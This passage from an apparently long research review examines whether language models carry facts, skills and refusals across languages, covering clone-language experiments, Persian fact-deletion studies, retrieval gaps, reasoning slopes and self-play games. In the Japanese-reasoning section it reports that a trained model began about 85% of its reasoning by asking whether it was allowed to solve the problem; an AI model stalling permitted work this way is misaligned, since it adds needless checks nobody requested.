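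| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

Most of the change happens between 20 and 50%. Gaber and colleagues describe this as a sharp threshold, but they tested no value in between, so the rise could be steep or fairly steady over that range.

Sharing a few tokens completely worked better than sharing all of them slightly. The score was already 59.9% when the clones shared only the most frequent 2% of tokens. The score also depended on how often the shared tokens appeared in text. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave a score of 66.9% when those tokens made up 69% of running text, and 51.7% when they made up 47%.

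Gaber and colleagues also gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and then let them change. The score was 78.6%, compared with 99% or more for the clones with nearly complete tying. The researchers conclude that training drives matching tokens apart. The drift was small, with matching embeddings still at a similarity of about 0.94 at the end, but it apparently reduced transfer by a fifth. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* found no harm from the same kind of start, but it measured loss on ordinary text, which may be less sensitive than the recall of particular facts.

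### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the barrier, removing them should help real languages as well. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words in the training data with English words from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. An Arabic sentence that means "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". Words missing from the dictionary are spelled out in Latin letters. The conversion is reversible because the method adds a number when two Arabic words have the same English translation.

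The equivalence score for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. For Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shared tokens did not help when their meanings were wrong. The score for Arabic was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when Arabic was only spelled in Latin letters.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the formula. Models learn most from the first few readings of a fact, so a straight line fits the data imperfectly. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve:

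accuracy in A = a · log(N_A + αN_B + 1) + b

Here α is the value of a reading in the other language. The curve fitted better than the straight line, but it gave English and Arabic a score of only 0.49% with the dictionary and 0.15% without it. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because at 0.49% a thousand readings in Arabic are worth about five in English, and on this curve five readings already produce about a quarter of the gain from a thousand. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve's three unknowns can compensate for one another. Both formulas rank the main conditions similarly, so the dictionary probably helps, but 12.6% shouldn't be taken literally as the value of an Arabic reading relative to an English one.

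Most of the barrier remains even by the more generous estimate. Invented names such as Cultramive are presumably not in the dictionary, and their Arabic spelling, converted letter by letter, need not match the English one. That can't be the whole explanation, because a second set of facts, about people with common names, gave a score of only 8.7%, though Gaber and colleagues consider that set less reliable. Arabic and English also differ in grammar and in the range of meanings each word covers, and the dictionary doesn't remove those differences.

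### Shared features, separate facts

These results are hard to reconcile with the shared features in trained models. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features for "small" in English, French and Chinese, and Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers even in a model trained without English. If a model represents smallness in one way for all its languages, it is unclear why it would have to learn about Cultramive separately in each.

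Part of the answer may be that some measures of similarity indicate sharing where there is none. In Gaber and colleagues' clones, the two sets of embeddings had much the same overall shape, but a token was no closer to its own copy than to an unrelated token. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that rotating the hidden states of one single-language model can recover those of another model trained on a different language. Similar geometry can therefore arise from the structure of language and the world, without any shared circuitry. This can't explain the intervention results, though, because the model must be using something common to both languages when features from an English prompt correctly change a French answer.

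Larger models might share facts as well as features. The scores of 0.9 and 5.9% for English and Arabic suggest this, but Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of a few points, and the score calculated with the curve falls from 0.15 to 0.09%. The larger model also read about 20 times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Clones gained nothing from scale, and a tenfold change in size made little difference in Blum and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has run these tests on a model close in size to the largest current ones, so scale might still help merge languages above 7 billion parameters.

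Longer training might also help merge languages, and clones are a fairly severe test of this. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* used 131 billion tokens, between 6 and 5,000 times the amount usually considered efficient for models of their size, and the clones still carried a penalty. Blum and colleagues saw no improvement from training ten times as long. Neither experiment used large amounts of real text in several languages, which contains connections that clones lack.

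Those connections are the best-tested explanation. Real languages share names, numbers, punctuation and borrowed words, and the results for partly shared clones show that even a small common vocabulary can have a large effect. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) controlled how much vocabulary the languages shared in bilingual models of real languages. With any overlap, the models' embeddings reflected relations of meaning across languages much more strongly than with separate vocabularies. Models with overlap also transferred better on tests of inference and question answering. Even shared tokens with different meanings helped, which seems to conflict with the failure of Gaber and colleagues' shuffled dictionary. But that dictionary gave almost every word a wrong partner, while real language pairs also share many tokens that have the same meaning in both.

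Shared words don't fully explain the merging, because English and Arabic also have some and their facts stayed separate. Gaber and colleagues increased the overlap by replacing only the Arabic tokens that had a direct English counterpart. These made up 47% of the English text and 35% of the Arabic. With a similar overlap, the clones had scored above 50%, but English and Arabic reached only 1.6%.

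Documents that mix languages could also help connect them. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on text that switches between English, Dutch and Chinese. This made the hidden states of translations more alike, especially across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on single-language documents. The results for facts are mixed. Swapping words between clones in 60% of documents raised Gaber and colleagues' equivalence score to 71.8%, but the best result for English and Arabic was 2.2%. The shared abilities of ordinary models don't seem to depend on mixed-language documents either. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents, which made up less than 2% of the training data, badly hurt translation but hardly changed results on other tests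 of understanding and reasoning across languages.

The remaining possibility is that general skills cross between languages more easily than particular facts. The concept of smallness comes up in a great many sentences, so a model has many opportunities to connect "small" and "petit". Cultramive comes up at most about a thousand times in each language. A result from Gaber and colleagues supports this explanation. Adding Arabic text lowered the smaller model's English perplexity from 20.51 to 19.53 even though facts did not transfer, so something other than the facts in the Arabic text was useful for English.

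However, general skills can also fail to cross. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, examined a rule of grammar. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with "dogs", its subject, and not with "donkey", the nearest noun. They trained models on a first language that included sentences of this kind, then on English text from which they had removed them. If the rule carried over, the models should handle such sentences better in English than models that had never seen any. The table gives this advantage in percentage points on the main test:

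| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Without shared tokens, even transfer from English to English brought almost no benefit, and a thousand shared tokens were enough to restore it. So, at least in this experiment, a general rule also needs shared tokens to transfer. The models were small, and their accuracy on the main test never rose above about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze everything except the embeddings while the models learned the second language. In ordinary training the whole network can adapt, so it might find a connection that these models could not.

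A combined explanation fits most of the evidence. Shared tokens first connect the languages in a model, and common concepts and rules benefit because they occur in many sentences around those tokens. A model can use a fact about a rare name in another language only if it recognises the name there, and the name may have no shared tokens. The layer where it recognises the name could also matter. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares bilingual models whose vocabulary was designed for 5 languages with models whose vocabulary was spread over 419. Representations in layers 9 to 15 were well aligned in both, but those in layers 0 to 8 were much better aligned in the models with the 5-language vocabulary. If a model looks up a fact as soon as it has read the name, it may do so before the layers that its languages share.

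None of these experiments tests that explanation as a whole. Gaber and colleagues compared the internal geometry of the two languages only for clones, so it isn't clear whether their English-Arabic model had the shared features seen in larger models. A direct test would look for shared features in a model and count the facts that transfer between its languages, while varying how often each name appears and whether both languages spell it the same way.

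## Whether facts, skills and refusals carry over between languages

If a model uses one procedure for all its languages, what it learns in one should work in the others. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions in several languages, even with commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect.

Correct answers in two languages don't prove that a fact carried over from one to the other. A model that gives Albert Einstein's place of death correctly in both English and Persian may have been trained on text stating it in each language. A wrong answer in Persian is also ambiguous, because the model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it in English but be unable to retrieve it when asked in Persian.

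### Real facts with the Persian evidence removed

The experiments with invented facts in the previous section avoided this ambiguity because the researchers controlled every mention of a fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied similar control to real facts. The researchers took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English so that it would not forget what it knew. For some versions of the model, they first deleted the evidence for 500 test facts from the Persian text.

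Each test gave the model the correct answer and four similar wrong ones. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, the wrong answers would be other Iranian cities, so matching a Persian name with an Iranian city would not be enough to identify the right one. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, all facts | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
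|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Deleting unrelated text did no harm, so the drop comes from the missing evidence. Deleting only the sentences that contained both subject and answer was not enough, probably because documents often spread a fact over several sentences.

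Of the facts the model answered correctly in English, it still got 39.9% right in Persian with every mention of the subject removed. That figure includes lucky guesses, so the share that transferred is smaller. If the model guesses right in Persian on 24.4% of the facts that did not carry over, as it did on facts it missed in English, then the share x that did carry over satisfies x + (1 − x) × 0.244 = 0.399, which gives about a fifth. This rough estimate is probably somewhat low, because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses.

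The 39.9% breaks down into 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world. The 25.0% is weak evidence about transfer, because the model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, which is about chance. That leaves about 24 facts, many of them probably guesses. The typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for the typical general one. Accuracy in Persian was close to chance for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, and 46 to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times.

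This test is harsher than ordinary training because the training data never included the subjects' names in Persian script, so the model had to connect the two spellings itself. Oji and colleagues therefore trained another version in which they put the names back in neutral sentences that did not reveal the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow, purely Persian representation of each name, or that the repetition itself lowered accuracy. Either way, including the names in the second language did not give the model access to what it had learned in the first. The study covers one small model and two languages with different scripts, so results could be better with larger models or closer languages.

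### Missing facts and unreachable ones

Models sometimes recall a fact better in a language other than English. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) asked models 3,871 multiple-choice questions, both in the original language and in English translation. The questions came from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, and many were about local matters.

| Model | Chinese / English | Korean / English | Arabic / English |
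|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% / 61.2% | 78.1% / 67.6% | 83.8% / 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% / 52.8% | 69.6% / 62.1% | 79.9% / 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% / 59.1% | 65.5% / 62.8% | 71.4% / 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% / 54.5% | 63.6% / 60.3% | 61.6% / 66.5% |

The models answered more accurately in the original language in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions are in Arabic, which neither model's developer lists among its main supported languages, so weak Arabic may have outweighed any advantage in local knowledge. Machine translation may have garbled some of the English questions. But when Kang and Kim told the models to think in the original language and answer in English, accuracy on the English questions rose in all twelve cases, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, though most of the gap remained. The models evidently contained some facts that they had trouble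 retrieving when asked in English.

When a model gets a fact right in one language but wrong in another, it has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it in the second language. It probably hasn't stored a fact that it gets wrong in both. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls questions about such facts "knowledge-dark" and finds that they are concentrated in particular countries.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated the two by varying the country as well as the language. They asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. Each question had versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. Here are the averages for English and Yorùbá, the language in which the models did worst:

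| Language of the question | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yorùbá | 11% | 28% | 27% |

The models seem to lack most of the Nigerian statistics, since they failed to give them even in English. They could give about half of the British and American figures in English but only a little over a quarter in Yorùbá, so some of what they knew in English did not carry over.

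Afolabi and colleagues also let the models answer the Nigerian questions in English while keeping the questions in the original language. Accuracy changed by less than two points, and they conclude that the models lack the facts. They are probably right about most of the facts, but answering in English only removes the difficulty of writing the answer in another language. A model could still fail to connect a Yorùbá question with a fact it learned in English. The British and American questions would have been a better test because there was more accuracy to recover.

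The stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, kept nearly all of their British and American facts in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Few of these figures can have appeared in Yorùbá text, so the strongest models probably did carry them over. The separation of facts in the small models of the previous section may therefore not apply to much larger ones. However, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that although larger open models answer more trivia questions, several with over 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably between languages.

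### Facts that a model reaches only some of the time

A model may also recall a stored fact unreliably. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was founded. In Hindi, the model reliably gave the right year, 1992. In other languages, its answers varied but centred on about the right year. A model with no access to the fact should have given dates unrelated to 1992.

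If this is the usual pattern, asking the same question many times and taking the most common reply should help. Suppose a model answering in Hebrew gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single reply is wrong 60% of the time, but the most common of many replies will almost always be right. If the model instead favoured one wrong answer, the most common reply would almost always be that wrong answer.

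Piratla and colleagues drew ten replies per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. As they combined more replies, the answers in different languages became more alike. They estimate that for 90 to 95% of questions, the replies in two languages are centred on the same answer. Various ways of combining replies raised the rate at which correct answers carried over by up to 12 percentage points.

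The 90 to 95% is a share of all questions, including those a model answers equally well or equally badly in both languages. The share could be much lower among questions the model gets right in only one language. Still, the improvement from repetition is hard to explain if the model stores each language's facts entirely separately. A weak connection between the question and the fact would explain it better.

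### Why reasoning seems to carry over better

Comparing models is harder than it looks, because a model that knows more in English will usually score higher in every other language, even if no larger share of its knowledge carries over. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this by asking each question ten times per language. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t the average share in the others, they fit a line through all the questions:

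t = m · s

With a slope m of 0.8, a model that answers a question correctly five times out of ten in the source language should answer it correctly four times out of ten in the others. On one test of facts, GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.4% in the other languages and GPT-OSS 20B scored 18.0%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. About the same proportion carried over in each model, and the larger one scored higher because it had learned more of the facts.

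Bajpai and colleagues applied this to 20 models on three tests. The source language was English for the tests of mathematics and academic questions. For the test of facts, it was the language of the only Wikipedia edition with an article on the subject.

| Test | Median slope, older models | Median slope, newer models | Same script as source | Different script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
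| Academic questions | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Facts from one Wikipedia edition | No clear improvement | No clear improvement | 0.79 | 0.62 |

By this measure, the newer models have nearly closed the gap in reasoning but not in factual recall. The researchers used a computer search to choose which recent models to group as "newer", and it grouped Claude Opus 4.7 with the older models on the academic questions, but the trend held when they split the models strictly by date. The test questions may also have been in some newer models' training data. A slope near 1 doesn't prove that a skill transferred between languages, since a model can also learn arithmetic directly from Spanish text.

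Writing the question in a different script made a large difference for facts but almost none for reasoning. This fits the previous section's suggestion that common concepts connect languages more easily than rare names, which look completely different in another script.

### One model playing against itself

Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, tried to set knowledge aside by having a model play games against itself, with each side reading the game in a different language. The rules, the board and the model are the same for both sides, so neither language should have an advantage. The researchers used six games, eight languages and three small models, for a total of 518,400 games. They scored language A against language B by

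margin = (wins for A − losses for A) / games played,

with each language taking both seats equally often. The margin runs from −1 to 1.

English was the strongest language on average in all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. The difference between a model's best and worst language averaged 0.28 in Gemma 4 E4B, 0.54 in Qwen3 4B and 0.56 in Ministral 3 3B. It was largest in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, and smallest in a simple form of poker. Part of the difference may come from trouble with the format, because a player who made an invalid move and failed to correct it lost the game.

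In Nim, players take objects from piles, and a simple calculation gives the winning move. Qwen and Ministral mentioned and followed this strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the mentions in those languages came from games in which the model had switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The models knew the strategy but seldom recalled it when reasoning in Arabic or Hebrew. Nim is therefore partly a test of knowledge, and the models had the same difficulty recalling that knowledge as they did in the tests of facts.

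The language a model writes its reasoning in can matter more than the language of the game. Gemma's weakest language in tic-tac-toe was German, with an average margin of −0.22. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, the margin rose to 0.20, close to the 0.25 it achieved entirely in English. The same change recovered about 60% of the difference in a path-building board game, but the results in poker were less consistent. In tic-tac-toe, the model evidently understood the German board well enough and lost most of its skill when reasoning in German. One possible reason is that it has to use language-specific late layers to write each word of its reasoning, even if the middle layers are shared.

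These models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently, and the mathematics results of Bajpai and colleagues suggest that they do.

### The cost of reasoning in Japanese

Training can change which language a model reasons in. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026), training rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for reasoning in Japanese. The model learned to write all its reasoning in Japanese, even when the question was in English.

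Training Qwen3 8B to reason in Japanese worked only on a version that had already trained on a large amount of additional Japanese text. That version switched to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. After 15,000 steps, the original Qwen3 8B still reasoned mostly in English, with Japanese in only 6 of 192 samples. Qwen3 can write Japanese, so its reasoning skill did not automatically combine with its ability to write the language.

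The Japanese-reasoning model roughly matched models that reasoned in English on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, but did worse on several Japanese ones. It also had no advantage on Japanese culture. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday Japanese morality, compared with 88.3% for the Japanese-trained model it started from, and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9%.

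Jinnai attributes these losses to training material that was mostly English and mostly about mathematics and code. The losses may therefore come more from this training method than from the use of Japanese. The method also had an odd effect on the model, which began about 85% of its reasoning samples by asking whether it was allowed to solve the problem. However, the tests limited every model to 4,096 tokens, which may have put the wordier English reasoning at a disadvantage and made the losses look smaller.

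The internal representation behind refusal of harmful requests largely carries over between well-resourced languages, but for low-resource languages transfer is uneven and depends on the source language, according to Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*

### How well alignment with English predicts performance

If shared representations make skills available in other languages, a model should do best in the languages where its hidden states most resemble those for English. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 44 languages, using models with 12 to 14 billion parameters from three families. It compared 27 ways of scoring this resemblance, or alignment, including the neuron-by-neuron correlation described in the section on measurement.

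The correlation between a language's alignment with English and the model's performance in that language was roughly 0.7 to 0.97, both for sorting texts by topic and for reading comprehension. These figures use the best of 27 scores for each model, chosen after the fact, which somewhat inflates them. The alignment scores and both tests also draw on the same kind of text.

Translation allows a more interesting comparison, because English need not be involved. For a translation from Hindi to Korean, Al Ali and colleagues combined three alignments and looked for the weights that best predicted quality:

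a · A(Hindi, English) + b · A(English, Korean) + (1 − a − b) · A(Hindi, Korean)

The direct alignment between the two languages received at most 12% of the weight, and often close to zero. The researchers take this as evidence that models use English as an internal pivot. But for seven pairs of closely related languages, the direct alignment received 84 to 88%.

The main result could be explained without English acting as a pivot. A language that aligns well with English usually aligns well with the others too, so alignment with English may be a good measure of how thoroughly the model has learned a language. More training text would improve both alignment and translation, even if the model never translated through English. The study changed nothing inside the models, so it cannot tell which explanation is right.

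These results and the nearest-neighbour measure of Holmström and colleagues show that internal similarity is useful for predicting which models and languages will do well, but much less useful for predicting what will carry over. Within a single model, mathematics can work almost equally well in two languages while an obscure fact is available in only one. Both get the same alignment score, because the score is an average over ordinary sentences. Reasoning about common things carries over best, facts about famous subjects carry over partly, and facts about rarely mentioned subjects carry over least.
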